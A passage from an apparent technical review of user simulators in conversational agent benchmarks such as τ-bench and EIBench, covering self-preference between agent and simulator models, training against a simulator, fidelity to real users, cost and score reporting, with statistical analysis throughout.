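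DeepSeek-V4-Pro rose by 8.9 points and Qwen3-Max fell by 5.8, a gap of 14.7 points in the direction that self-preference predicts. A permutation test estimates how often a gap this large would arise by chance. If being the simulator's own model made no difference, any two of the 15 agents could equally well have taken these two agents' places. Of the 15 × 14 = 210 ways to assign the places, only 2 give a gap of at least 14.7 points, so the p-value is about 0.01. This is fairly strong evidence that the two agents benefited from their own simulators.

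Other Qwen agents didn't benefit from having Qwen3-Max as the simulator. If it raised the scores of Qwen agents in general, they should have lost points when DeepSeek-V4-Pro replaced it. Qwen3.6-Max-Preview and Qwen3-32B each gained about 2 points, and Qwen3-8B lost 1.3. The three gained 1.0 points on average, compared with 1.4 for the ten agents unrelated to either simulator. In this benchmark, the advantage seems to come from using the same model as agent and simulator rather than from sharing a model family.

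These two agents also account for most of the disagreement between the rankings. The rank correlation is about 0.7 with all 15 agents and rises to 0.93 when Zhu and colleagues leave out the two self-scored agents.

The experiment can't show how the advantage arises. Qwen3-Max may interpret its own replies more accurately, in which case the advantage would come from the conversation itself, or it may give higher scores to its own style, which would be judging bias. Judging bias wouldn't affect a benchmark like τ-bench, where code computes the reward, so EIBench's 7-point advantage is weak evidence of what to expect there.

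### Simulator mistakes and noise between runs

Yano and colleagues tested for bias by measuring the simulator's errors rather than the agent's score. With GLM-5.2 as the simulator, GPT-5.6 Sol found a serious simulator error in 23.9% of conversations with the GLM-5.2 agent, 22.1% with Qwen3.5-397B and 18.3% with Qwen3.5-9B. GLM-5.2 didn't make fewer serious errors with an agent that used the same model, which Yano and colleagues take as a sign that it has no bias towards its own model.

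With Qwen3.5-397B as the simulator, the rates were 45.6% for Qwen3.5-397B as the agent, 50.0% for GLM-5.2 and 34.3% for Qwen3.5-9B. For the two large models alone, the average rates are almost the same, at 34.8% for same-model pairs and 36.1% for mixed pairs. Qwen3.5-9B had the lowest rate with both simulators, so its low rate with the Qwen simulator isn't evidence of a family effect.

The same study's retail failures hint at compounded mistakes. With the Japanese guideline, the judge blamed the simulated GLM-5.2 customer for more than twice as many failures by the GLM-5.2 agent as by the Qwen3.5-397B agent. However, it blamed the same customer about as often for failures by gemma-4-31b, which is unrelated to GLM. Error counts also don't capture the most likely form of advantage, in which the simulator follows its instruction but shares the agent's assumptions.

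Sharing a model family might affect how much scores vary between runs as well as how high they are. Seshadri and colleagues suggest that closeness between agent and simulator makes results steadier, but their evidence is one pairing of gpt-4o with itself. Even if one simulator halved the standard deviation between runs compared with another, an 80% chance of detecting the difference would require about 17 runs with each. Showing that the shared family caused it would require several such comparisons. This matters because a steadier simulated user would probably raise the agent's pass^k.

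### Agents trained against the simulator that tests them

An agent may have an advantage with a simulator from another developer if it was trained with that simulator. Many agents now learn by reinforcement learning in conversation with a simulated user, and they may pick up tricks that work only on that user. Readers can't tell from an agent's name which simulator it trained with, since a Qwen agent may have trained with an OpenAI model as the simulated customer.

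*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) reports that assistants trained with a model role-playing the user can score highly with that model but badly with other kinds of simulator. An assistant trained with a simulator fine-tuned to play the user did better, and it remained the strongest when tested with a second simulator fine-tuned on different data.

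EIBench shows how much this can affect a leaderboard. Zhu and colleagues trained two Qwen models with Qwen3-Max as the simulated user, then tested them with both simulators.

| Agent | Qwen3-Max as user (used in training) | DeepSeek-V4-Pro as user (new) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, original | −22.4 | −23.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | +22.4 | +16.6 |
| Qwen3-32B, original | +3.4 | +5.8 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained | +28.7 | +18.9 |

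Training raised the 8B model's score by 44.8 points with Qwen3-Max, the user simulator it trained with, and by 40.3 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which was new to it, so most of the gain carried over. The 32B model gained 25.3 points with Qwen3-Max but only 13.1 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so about half of its gain depended on the simulator. The trained 32B model beats all 15 agents on the leaderboard when Qwen3-Max plays the user, but it would come eighth with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Before this training, the Qwen models did no better than other agents with Qwen3-Max, so the advantage is more likely to come from training with that simulator than from sharing a model family with it.

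The drop for the 8B model was largest in scenes about comforting the user (9.1 points) and building rapport (8.2 points). Zhu and colleagues suggest that these scenes depend more on subjective judgments of warmth, while repairing trust or holding a boundary involves more concrete behaviour. If they are right, a benchmark with a database check should show a smaller advantage.

*Not Every User Says It All* includes a test on one such benchmark, τ²-bench. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-4B on the benchmark's retail tasks, once with gpt-oss-20b as the customer and once with gpt-oss-120b. They tested each agent with both customers on 34 tasks, three times per task, at two points in training.

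| Customer in training | Success (%), gpt-oss-20b as customer | Success (%), gpt-oss-120b as customer |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, 4 epochs | 41.2 | 36.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b, 4 epochs | 37.3 | 45.1 |
| gpt-oss-20b, 8 epochs | 43.1 | 44.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b, 8 epochs | 46.1 | 44.1 |

After four epochs, each agent did better than the other when tested with the customer it had trained with. The lead was 3.9 points with gpt-oss-20b as the customer and 8.8 points with gpt-oss-120b. After eight epochs, the agent trained with gpt-oss-120b led by 3.0 points when gpt-oss-20b was the customer, and the two agents were level when gpt-oss-120b was the customer.

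The researchers are right not to regard the early advantage as stable. The two early gaps add up to 12.7 points, but with 102 conversations per cell, this sum has a standard error of about 10 points. They also trained only one agent with each customer, so we can't tell whether a second training run would give the same pattern. The later reversal is just as likely to be noise.

Other trained agents have kept their gains with a simulated user they hadn't trained with. *DiscoverLLM* (2026) trained an assistant based on Llama-3.1-8B with Gemini 3 Flash as the user, and the assistant still beat the best alternative when GPT-5.4-mini or Claude Haiku 4.5 played the user. In Chuang and colleagues' experiment, the small Qwen model learned from conversations with a GPT-5 user. Under the same judge, it gained 2.7 points less with a Gemini user than with the GPT-5 user, a difference well within the noise.

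The evidence that agents learn to suit one simulator is therefore strongest where the simulator also supplies the score. If the original version of the model is available, testing for this takes only four combinations, with the original and trained versions each run with the training simulator and a new one.

### A design that would settle the question

A leaderboard that tests every major model family with a single simulator can't avoid the problem by banning same-family pairings. *Enjoy Your Talk* (2026), a dialogue benchmark, requires the simulator, the judge and the tested model to come from different families. Yet it uses a Gemini model as both simulator and judge, and two of the 17 models it tests are also Gemini models.

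A direct test would take one agent and one simulator from each of K families and run every agent with every simulator. As with the Claw-Eval table, the estimate is the average of the K same-family cells minus the average of all the others. Its standard error is

√((s²/R + σ²)/(K − 1)),

where s is the standard deviation between runs, R is the number of runs per cell, and σ is the typical size of the interaction between unrelated models. More runs reduce only the first term. MiniMax-M2.5's 9-point shift suggests that the second can be large, and only more families will average it out.

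Suppose s is 2.7 points, as in Seshadri and colleagues' experiment, and σ is 3 points. Testing four families with 12 runs per cell on 115 retail tasks takes about 22,000 conversations and gives an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of 5.0 points. Testing eight families with 3 runs per cell takes the same number of conversations and gives the same chance of detecting an advantage of 3.6 points.

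Code should compute the reward, so that no judge's preferences enter the score. Including two models from each family would also be useful. EIBench suggests that an identical model and a sibling can behave quite differently, and an experiment with only one model per family can't separate the two cases.

If an advantage appears, the transcripts can help explain it. Agents in same-family pairs should be able to pass with fewer questions if they benefit from shared assumptions. Researchers could test whether wording is responsible by having a model from a third family rephrase every simulator message without changing its content. If the advantage disappears, the agent was probably benefiting from familiar phrasing.

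Few operators will run thousands of conversations for this test, but most can add one simulator from another family and rerun all their agents. They can then calculate D for the agents related to either simulator and compare it with the shifts of the unrelated agents, as in the permutation test on EIBench. This requires a good number of agents. With only five, there are 20 ways to place two related agents, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.05.

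## Choosing a simulator, or several

An operator who swaps simulators can find that the old and new ones score the same agent 15 points apart or rank two agents in opposite orders. The operator can't tell from the scores which simulator to trust, so they need an outside standard. A good simulator might be one that follows the benchmark's instructions, behaves like a real customer, or ranks agents as real users would. It also has to be affordable, and the exact model should still be available when next year's agents are tested.

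The right standard for a simulator depends on what the leaderboard is meant to show. If it is meant to show only that an agent can serve a customer who behaves as scripted, how closely the simulator follows the script matters most. To show that the agent would do well with real customers, some of the evidence has to come from people.

### Resemblance to people

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* is the largest comparison of people and simulators on τ-bench. Its 451 participants, all US residents, played the customer using the instructions a simulator would normally get. In three separate groups, they covered all 165 tasks with a GPT-5.2 agent. Each of the 31 simulators did the same tasks with the same agent.

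The researchers combine six comparisons in a User-Sim Index (USI), which runs from 0 to 100:

USI = (D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + (1 − ECE) × 100 + Eval)/6

D1 covers communication style, D2 how much information the user gives and when, D3 questions and expressions of doubt, and D4 frustration, accusations and changes of plan. Eval measures how closely the model's ratings of the agent match people's ratings. ECE, the expected calibration error, measures how much the agent's success rates differ between simulated and real users.

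Code computes D1 to D4 by counting features of the messages. If a feature has the value M for the simulator and H for people, its score is

100 × 2 × min(M, H)/(M + H).

For example, GPT-4o used a polite expression in 49.0% of its messages, compared with 15.3% for people, for a score of 48. Only 1.0% of its messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0% of people's, for a score of 7. In one retail task, the agent asked for a name and ZIP code, and a participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o gave the same facts in a full sentence beginning with "Sure!". It finished the task in three turns, while the participant took eight.

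| User | USI | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| People (compared with other people) | 92.7 | 0.081 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 76.0 | 0.119 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 74.7 | 0.111 |
| GPT-5.1 | 73.5 | 0.172 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.5 | 0.125 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 61.7 | 0.101 |
| Claude-3.7-Sonnet | 60.3 | 0.081 |
| Claude-Opus-4 | 59.2 | 0.139 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 has the highest index, but its score is still well below the level at which people resemble one another. A model's general ability doesn't reliably predict how closely it resembles people. Newer GPT models tend to score higher, but Gemini-3.1-Pro scores 13 points below the much older Gemini-2.0-Flash, and Claude-Opus-4 scores 10 points below the small Qwen2.5-7B.

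The GPT-5.2 agent passed 63.6% of tasks with people. It passed more with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%, and fewer with four models fine-tuned to imitate users or human conversation. The researchers attributed the lower scores to these models' trouble following complex instructions, not to greater realism. One of the four, UserLM-8B, sometimes opened the conversation as if it were the customer-service agent.

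The index is only a rough guide for a leaderboard, because four of its six parts concern how the messages read. It also gives rare habits as much weight as common ones. In a smaller test, people asked for clarification in 0.8% of their messages and GPT-5-mini never did, so the model would score 0 on that feature. If it asked in 1% of its messages, that score would rise to 89 and the index would rise by about 3 points.

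Simulators that write like people don't necessarily give agents realistic success rates. Across the 31 simulators, the correlation between the average of D1 to D4 and the calibration error (ECE) is only −0.15, calculated here from the published table. Claude-3.7-Sonnet has the lowest calibration error, equal to the error between groups of people, but ranks 28th on the index. Many of the calibration errors are too close to rank with confidence, which may hide some of the relationship. Still, an operator who cares about scores should check ECE separately.

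### Success rates with real customers

To calculate the calibration error, researchers sort tasks into difficulty levels and compare success rates within each level. Seshadri and colleagues use

ECE = Σ wᵢ × |sᵢ(people) − sᵢ(simulator)|,

where sᵢ is the agent's success rate at level i and wᵢ is that level's share of the human conversations. They chose 18 retail tasks, three at each of six levels, from tasks that a gpt-4o agent never completed in five runs with a gpt-4o customer to tasks that it always completed. Participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria then tried four tasks each with the same agent.

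With US participants, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time. The simulated average was 50% by design, because the six levels of simulated success run evenly from 0% to 100%. The averages therefore differ by about 5 points, but the calibration error is 15.1 points, because overestimates and underestimates don't cancel in that measure. On tasks that the agent had never completed with the simulator, it succeeded with 30.8% of people. On tasks with a 60% simulated success rate, it succeeded with only 39.0% of people.

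Part of this error would probably appear even without human participants. Seshadri and colleagues used the same five runs to sort the tasks and to calculate the simulator's success rates. A task that failed all five times may have done so partly by chance, and would tend to do better in a rerun with the same simulator. If true success rates were spread evenly between 0% and 100%, the expected results of a rerun would differ from the original levels by 8.6 points on average. The 15.1-point error therefore probably overstates how poorly gpt-4o represents US customers. Running the simulator again after sorting the tasks would solve this problem.

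The differences between groups of people are harder to dismiss, because the simulated runs are the same for every group. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of the time with speakers of African American Vernacular English, with calibration errors of 11.7 and 20.3 points respectively. The difference in success remained significant after the researchers controlled for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Among participants aged 55 and over, the success rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, although the second figure comes from only 22 people. Differences between countries were smaller and not significant.

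No single simulated customer can match two groups whose success rates are 11 points apart. An operator who wants a realistic simulator must first decide which customers it should represent, and may need a separate simulator for each group.

Neither study shows whether simulators rank agents correctly, because each had people use only one agent. A simulator that raised every agent's score by 14 points would be badly calibrated but would still rank the agents correctly.

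### Agreement with the ranking from real users

Zhou and colleagues compared rankings of nine agents that build web apps, games, design assets and automated workflows. To get a reference ranking, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 label real users' reactions in about 1,000 sessions per agent. An agent gained a point when the user accepted its work or ended the session, and lost one when the user corrected or rejected it. Each agent's score was its total points divided by the number of labelled reactions. Six simulators then replayed 351 other real sessions with the same nine agents, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the simulators' reactions.

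The table shows three scores out of 100. The first measures how well the simulated ranking and the gaps between agents match the reference. The second compares simulated and real users as groups. The third measures whether each simulated user keeps the goals, requirements and manner of the person it represents.

| Simulator | Agent ranking | Users as a group | Individual users |
|---|---|---|---|
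| SimulatorArena method, gpt-5-mini | 57 | 79 | 74 |
| Sonnet 5 with user profile | 47 | 87 | 83 |
| Terra with user profile | 42 | 73 | 84 |
| Luna with user profile | 40 | 72 | 78 |
| τ²-bench method, gpt-4.1 | 33 | 82 | 74 |
| MIMESIS-9B | 27 | 82 | 61 |

The SimulatorArena method agrees best with the reference ranking, putting 30 of the 36 pairs of agents in the same order as real users do, for a Kendall correlation of 0.67. Sonnet 5 puts 26 pairs in the same order, for a correlation of 0.44. If nine agents were ranked at random, a correlation at least as far from zero as 0.67 would occur about 1% of the time, and one at least as far as 0.44 about 12% of the time. This is good evidence that the SimulatorArena method ranks agents better than chance, but only weak evidence that Sonnet 5 does.

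The most lifelike simulators aren't the best at ranking agents. MIMESIS-9B resembles real users as a group slightly better than the SimulatorArena method does, but it is the worst of the six simulators at ranking agents. The simulators differ in their prompts as well as their models, so the table can't show which models are best. The τ²-bench method may do better on the customer-service tasks it was written for.

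One replay suggests how a plausible simulated user can hide differences between agents. The user wanted a logo and banner for a YouTube channel. One agent produced both images, while the other supplied only prompts for creating them elsewhere. The simulated user called both results "perfect". If simulated users often respond this way, better agents will get too little credit.

EIBench, the benchmark for managing a user's emotions, also checked its rankings against human judgments. Zhu and colleagues collected more than 4,000 comparisons in which a person talked to two anonymous agents in the same scenario and picked the better one. The human ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.82 with the ranking produced by Qwen3-Max as the simulated user and 0.70 with the one produced by DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Each correlation excludes the simulator's own model from the agents ranked. With 14 agents in each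 correlation, the two values are too close to show that Qwen3-Max is the better simulator.

As simulated users, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro each order roughly one in five pairs of the other 13 agents differently from people (16 of 78 pairs for Qwen3-Max and 18 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro). Both simulators rank Gemini-3-Flash in the middle of the table, but people rank it second among all 15 agents. Zhu and colleagues read some of the conversations and suggest that people liked how the Gemini agents presented a problem as something to solve together.

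We can't infer from these results how often a τ-bench simulator misorders agents, because in both studies the score came from the user's reactions, whereas τ-bench uses a database check. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, people judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check to be successful, so even a perfectly realistic simulated customer wouldn't make the benchmark measure customer satisfaction.

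The same researchers suggest using simulators for broad comparisons and then having people complete a smaller set of tasks. A moderately sized set can be affordable, but it can reliably detect only fairly large differences. If agents pass about 64% of tasks, an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point lead requires about 360 human conversations per agent, and a 5-point lead requires about 1,450. Giving both agents the same tasks should reduce these numbers somewhat.

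### When the standards disagree

τ²-bench's instruction to disclose facts progressively is realistic in one respect, because people in the τ-bench study put less of what they wrote into their first two messages than simulators usually did. But a simulator could follow the instruction perfectly and still resemble no real customer. It might answer every question in polished prose, never forget anything and never become impatient.

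*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* reports an attempt to make GPT-5-mini more lifelike by changing its prompt. The new instructions were to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration after errors. On 50 tasks, the share of its words that came in the first two messages fell from 43% to 38%, closer to the human figure of 32%. But the share of messages containing a dash rose from 59% to 73%, compared with 1.7% for people, and expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6%. The index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the calibration error grew from 0.18 to 0.29.

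The new prompt changed several things at once, so we can't tell whether gradual disclosure lowered the score. The test does show that prompting a model to behave more like a person can have the opposite effect.

A fault in a simulator can also make it look more realistic. When Zhou and colleagues forced simulated users to stop early, the simulated users as a group resembled real users more closely on some measures. The original simulator wrote more messages than real users did, so cutting its sessions short brought their length closer to that of real sessions. But stopping early also gave the simulated users less chance to inspect the work and ask for corrections, which is their role in the benchmark.

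Human reference data can be biased in the other direction. The τ-bench study kept a participant's conversation only if a GPT-5 judge found that the person had followed the role and completed the survey carefully. This filter removes careless participants, but it may also remove some of the variety that distinguishes people from simulators. In a check of 51 conversations, the judge rejected 15, including 6 that a researcher had accepted.

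For a τ-bench leaderboard, it makes sense to require first that a simulator stick to the facts and goal it is given, because a simulated customer who asks for the wrong product spoils the task, however natural they sound. Human-likeness can then help choose between simulators that meet this requirement. No published comparison scores people and simulators on the same fidelity criteria, so we don't know how often ordinary participants would fail those criteria.

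### Screening candidates for errors

Yano and colleagues chose the simulator for J-tau, their Japanese version of τ-bench, by comparing candidates' error rates. They considered only open-weight models that fit on eight H100 GPUs. They included Qwen3-235B as a candidate because leaderboards such as Artificial Analysis already use it.

They ran each candidate simulator with two strong agents and a much weaker one, since a simulator may behave well only when the agent is competent. GPT-5.6 Sol then labelled the errors in every user message by severity and type, including invented facts, missed actions, information revealed too early and unnatural Japanese. The table gives the percentage of conversations with an error serious enough to affect the result.

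| Simulator | GLM-5.2 as agent | Qwen3.5-397B as agent | Qwen3.5-9B as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 23.9 | 22.1 | 18.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 50.0 | 45.6 | 34.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 49.3 | 52.3 | 41.7 |

GLM-5.2 had the lowest rate of serious errors with every agent, so the choice among these three was easy. Its rate is still high, at about one conversation in five. It's useful to set a maximum acceptable error rate before comparing candidates, since otherwise the least bad model gets chosen even if it makes too many errors.

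A simulator that does well in one setting may do poorly in another. A model listed as Qwen3-235B had the most human-like communication style of the 31 simulators in the English τ-bench study, but in Yano and colleagues' study, Qwen3-235B made serious errors in 42 to 52% of Japanese conversations. The studies measured different things and may have used different versions of the model. An operator should therefore test candidates with the language, domains and prompt that the leaderboard will use.

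The simulator's prompt deserves as much attention as its model. Yano and colleagues kept their Japanese guideline for the simulator, although the English one had led to fewer simulator-caused failures, because they wanted a benchmark entirely in Japanese. That is defensible for their purpose, but an operator who mainly wants fewer simulator errors would choose the English one.

### How much fidelity to pay for

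Jain and Sandhu suggest choosing the cheapest simulator that reaches a required level of fidelity. If C(U) is the cost of simulator U and q is the minimum User Fidelity Score (UFS), the share of conversations in which the simulator breaks none of its instructions, the rule is

choose the U with the lowest C(U) among those with UFS(U) ≥ q.

| Simulator | UFS | Cost per conversation | GPT-5.5 agent's mean score (%) |
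|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 0.864 | $0.0558 | 79.6 |
| Gemma-31B | 0.845 | $0.0175 | 73.7 |
| Sonnet-4-6 | 0.778 | $0.1841 | 78.4 |
| Gemma-26B | 0.759 | $0.0147 | 72.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.752 | $0.0063 | 72.0 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 0.612 | $0.0249 | 77.9 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.599 | $0.0144 | 64.4 |

If q is 0.75, GPT-4.1-mini is enough. At 0.84, the rule picks Gemma-31B. At 0.86, only Gemini-3.5-Flash qualifies, and it costs 3.2 times as much as Gemma-31B. The rule never picks Sonnet-4-6, Qwen3.6-35B or GPT-5.4-mini, because for each of them another simulator is both cheaper and more faithful.

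The experiment can't reliably distinguish 0.84 from 0.86. Gemini-3.5-Flash leads Gemma-31B by 0.019, and the single-run formula gives a standard error of about 0.026 for that gap, so a rerun could easily reverse their order. An operator who insists on 0.86 would pay three times as much for an improvement that the experiment doesn't establish.

The average also hides differences between domains. On telecom, Gemma-31B has a UFS of 0.781 and Gemini-3.5-Flash has 0.711. If the operator requires at least 0.75 in every domain, Gemma-31B is the only one of the seven that qualifies. A minimum for each domain is probably the better rule, since a high score in retail doesn't improve the telecom conversations.

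Cost matters less for a leaderboard than for training. One run through the 375 tasks costs about $7 with Gemma-31B as the customer and $21 with Gemini-3.5-Flash. Testing 25 agents four times each would cost about $660 with Gemma or $2,100 with Gemini, not counting the cost of running the agents. In reinforcement learning, 64 conversations for each of 1,000 tasks cost about $1,100 with Gemma or $3,600 with Gemini, and training may repeat this many times. Jain and Sandhu took the price of the open-weight models from public hosting rates in August 2026, so the comparison needs updating before anyone relies on it.

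The cheaper simulator, Gemma-31B, also changes the scores. The GPT-5.5 agent scored 5.9 points lower with it than with Gemini-3.5-Flash, even though the two simulators have nearly the same fidelity. An operator who switches an existing leaderboard to Gemma-31B to save money would have to rerun the earlier agents.

### Leaving less to the model

The operator can make the choice of model less important by letting code handle more of the user's part. τ²-bench's telecom tasks do this to some extent, because the simulator has to operate the phone through tools.

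When Jain and Sandhu swapped simulators, the agent's score changed less than half as much on telecom as on airline or retail, which fits the idea that user tools reduce the simulator's influence. But the agent passed most telecom tasks with every simulator, which left less room for variation, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the tools. A better test would run the same telecom tasks with and without user tools.

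Tools help only if the simulator calls them instead of describing the action. In one of the Japanese benchmarks that Yano and colleagues studied, the simulator is instructed to send either a tool call or a message each turn, but not both. Code could enforce tool use more strictly by checking each action the simulator reports against the tool log and regenerating the message if there is no matching call.

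Code can also control what the simulator reveals, as in AppWorld-UL's fixed list of answers and TurnFlow's rules for the user's next move. A τ-bench operator could go further and keep a fact out of the simulator's prompt until the agent asks for it, so that the simulator can't disclose it too early. But the operator would need a way to detect that the agent has asked, and if a language model does this, its mistakes become a new source of variation.

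A similar rule could prevent early endings by ignoring the stop marker until the customer has raised every request in the instruction. The rule shouldn't check whether the database is correct, because the customer would then keep the conversation open exactly when the agent had made a mistake, giving the agent a hint that no real customer could.

Zhou and colleagues gave their simulated user the contents of text files, file details and summaries of errors, and told it to base its approval on them. The simulated user still called the YouTube package perfect, although the agent had produced no image files. A programmatic check for those files would have caught this.

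Such rules make the user more predictable and less like a person. A customer who can only supply facts from a list won't misremember an order or change their mind unless the designer scripts it. This is acceptable when testing whether agents follow policy, but it weakens any claim about how they would handle real customers.

### One pinned simulator or a panel

After screening, an operator still has to choose between one fixed simulator and a panel of simulators from several model families. The best argument for a single open-weight model is that the operator can keep the same files for years, whereas providers withdraw hosted models. When planning their study, Seshadri and colleagues considered Claude Sonnet 3.5, which the original τ-bench work had used, but it had been withdrawn in October 2025. A leaderboard that depended on it could no longer add new agents on equal terms.

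To pin a simulator, the operator has to fix the exact weights, their numerical precision, the prompt, the settings and the serving software. Anyone with suitable hardware can then repeat the runs. But the leaderboard only measures how agents do with one simulated customer. Agents related to the simulator's model may have an advantage, and developers can train their agents against it.

A panel reduces the influence of any one simulator. Suppose each agent gets N runs, spread evenly over J simulators. If s is the standard deviation between runs and σ is the typical size of the agent–simulator interaction, the standard error of one agent's lead over another is

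√(2 × (σ²/J + s²/N)).

If s is 2.7 points and σ is 3 points, as before, and each agent has 12 runs, the standard error is 4.4 points with one simulator and 2.4 with four, although the number of conversations is the same. This calculation treats the simulators as a sample of those the operator might have used. If the leaderboard is meant only to rank agents with one named simulator, the interaction is part of what it measures, and the standard error is 1.1 points. The case for a panel therefore depends on wanting a conclusion that holds beyond one simulator.

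Averaging simulators' scores removes only the errors they don't share. The rankings from EIBench's two simulators have a correlation of 0.93 with each other, higher than either has with the human ranking. When both models are excluded from the agents being ranked, the correlation with the human ranking is 0.80 for Qwen3-Max and 0.69 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Averaging their scores gives 0.77 (calculated here from Zhu and colleagues' table), which is no better than Qwen3-Max alone. A larger or more varied panel might do better, but agreement among its members isn't evidence that people would agree with them.

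A panel is more useful against favouritism. In EIBench, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro each ranked far higher as agents when they also played the user than when the other model did. People ranked them eighth and ninth, much closer to their ranks under the other simulator. With a panel, an operator could leave out any simulator related to the agent being scored. Because some simulators are more generous than others, the operator would first have to subtract each simulator's average score across the unrelated agents from the scores it gives.

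Panels also make some scores harder to interpret. If an agent always passes a task with one simulator and always fails it with another, its pass^2 is 0.5 when calculated for each simulator and averaged, but 0.25 when each trial draws one of the two at random. The operator should normally calculate pass^k separately for each simulator, so that the score still measures consistency with the same simulator.

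Every simulator in a panel has to pass the same screening, because one that often abandons its goal adds errors as well as variety. The simulators also need to stay available. If each agent scores the same with three simulators and 8 points higher with a fourth, losing the fourth lowers every agent's average by 2 points.

For most leaderboards, the practical choice is to test all agents with one pinned open-weight simulator, then use a panel of several simulators to compare near-equal agents at the top. Running five agents five times on 114 tasks with three extra simulators takes 8,550 conversations. At Gemma-31B's price, the simulated customers would cost about $150, and the agents would probably cost much more. If the simulators on the panel rank two agents in different orders, the operator can list those agents as tied.

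The pinned simulator will eventually need replacing, perhaps because a better one appears or because too many agents have trained with it. Before retiring it, the operator should run all the current agents with both the old and the new simulator. The operator can then compare new agents with all the current ones on the same simulator.

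## Reporting the simulator and the uncertainty it adds

Readers need to know which simulator a leaderboard uses so they can tell whether two published scores come from the same test. The main τ-bench leaderboards use different models to play the customer, and some make it easier than others to find out which one.

### Which model plays the customer today

The usual simulator has changed as the benchmark has developed. The first τ-bench experiments used gpt-4, and the example command in the code for Sierra's *tau-bench* uses gpt-4o. The examples in version 0.2.0 of the τ²-bench code use gpt-4.1. The submission rules that Barres and colleagues supply with that version require submitters to run every task in retail, airline and telecom, and to use the same simulator and simulator settings in all three domains. The rules don't prescribe a simulator, so two entries can use different ones.

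Sierra's *τ-Bench leaderboard*, at taubench.com, lets readers check which simulator was used by linking each entry to experiment data, complete conversations and code. Sierra created it partly because developers rarely publish prompts and settings with their scores. Entries with complete conversations count as verified, which means the result has been independently confirmed, but two verified entries may have used different simulators. According to Steel.dev's *τ-bench leaderboard*, a third-party tracker last updated in April 2026, the taubench.com results for GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used GPT-5.2 as the simulated customer, with reasoning enabled.

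Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks models, runs the telecom tasks itself. The text of its *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark* page lists each agent's score, cost, speed and token use, but not the simulator. Yano and colleagues identify the simulator as Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507. If every agent on the page was tested with that simulator, their scores can be compared with one another, but not with entries on taubench.com that used GPT-5.2 as the simulator.

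Scores that developers publish themselves are the hardest to compare. Steel.dev's tracker lists no simulator for the results it takes from StepFun, Z.ai and Xiaomi, although the developers' own reports may name one. The tracker warns that prompts, tool definitions and numbers of trials differ between submissions, but the warning doesn't mention the simulator. It lists GLM-4.7 at 87.4%, from the developer's documentation, and its successor GLM-5 at 63.2%, from taubench.com. Because the sources differ and only the GLM-5 score has a named simulator, we can't tell how much of the 24-point gap comes from the models.

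### One agent with two scores

*HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026), the technical report on a model from the South Korean company Naver, does name its simulators. It gives τ²-bench results for three agents, once with GPT-4.1 simulating the customer and once with GPT-5.1. The table shows success rates in per cent, with the GPT-4.1 result before each arrow and the GPT-5.1 result after it. We calculated the means.

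| Domain | HyperCLOVA X as agent | GPT-5.1 as agent | Qwen3-235B as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 58.0 → 58.0 | 64.0 → 64.0 | 36.8 → 41.6 |
| Retail | 71.6 → 67.2 | 78.1 → 73.6 | 51.4 → 58.4 |
| Telecom | 65.1 → 92.3 | 80.9 → 81.2 | 20.5 → 24.2 |
| Mean | 64.9 → 72.5 | 74.3 → 72.9 | 36.2 → 41.4 |

HyperCLOVA X has two correct scores on telecom that are 27 points apart. When GPT-5.1 simulates the customer for both agents, HyperCLOVA X scores 11 points higher than the GPT-5.1 agent. A reader who compares HyperCLOVA X's lower score, 65.1%, with the GPT-5.1 agent's 81.2% would wrongly conclude that GPT-5.1 is 16 points better.

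No fixed correction would make the two articles' scores comparable. Adding 27 points to every telecom score measured with GPT-4.1 would be right for HyperCLOVA X but would put the GPT-5.1 agent far too high, because its score hardly changed with the simulator.

The two agents also seem to have changed places on telecom. Even if each score comes from a single run of 114 tasks, the GPT-5.1 agent leads by 2.7 standard errors with GPT-4.1 as the customer and trails by 2.5 with GPT-5.1 as the customer. None of the flipped pairs in Yano and colleagues' experiment had leads this clear in both directions. This result calls for some caution because it is the most striking of nine comparisons (three pairs of agents in three domains), but the lead changed by 26.9 points, or 3.7 standard errors, which is too much for that selection to explain.

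The change in the means is less dramatic. The GPT-5.1 agent stays ahead, but its lead shrinks from 9.4 points to 0.4. Two agents each have identical airline scores with both customers, which would be a little surprising if the runs were separate, so the means deserve less weight than the telecom scores.

### What more runs can't average out

The margin of error next to a score often covers only part of the uncertainty. For example, Yano and colleagues report the GLM-5.2 agent's retail score as 81.6 ± 1.8, where 1.8 is the standard deviation over three runs. All three runs used the same simulator, so the 1.8 doesn't include any variation from changing the simulator.

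To include the rest, suppose an agent attempts T tasks R times with each of J simulators. If someone repeated the whole exercise with new tasks and new simulators of the same kind, the agent's average score would vary, with a variance of about

σ_t²/T + σ_u²/J + σ²/J + s²/(J × R).

σ_t measures how much the agent's chance of passing differs from task to task, and σ_u measures how much simulators differ in how easy they make the tasks for all agents. As before, σ is the typical size of the agent–simulator interaction, and s is the standard deviation between runs of the whole benchmark.

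| Source of variation | Term | What reduces it | In the gap between two agents |
|---|---|---|---|
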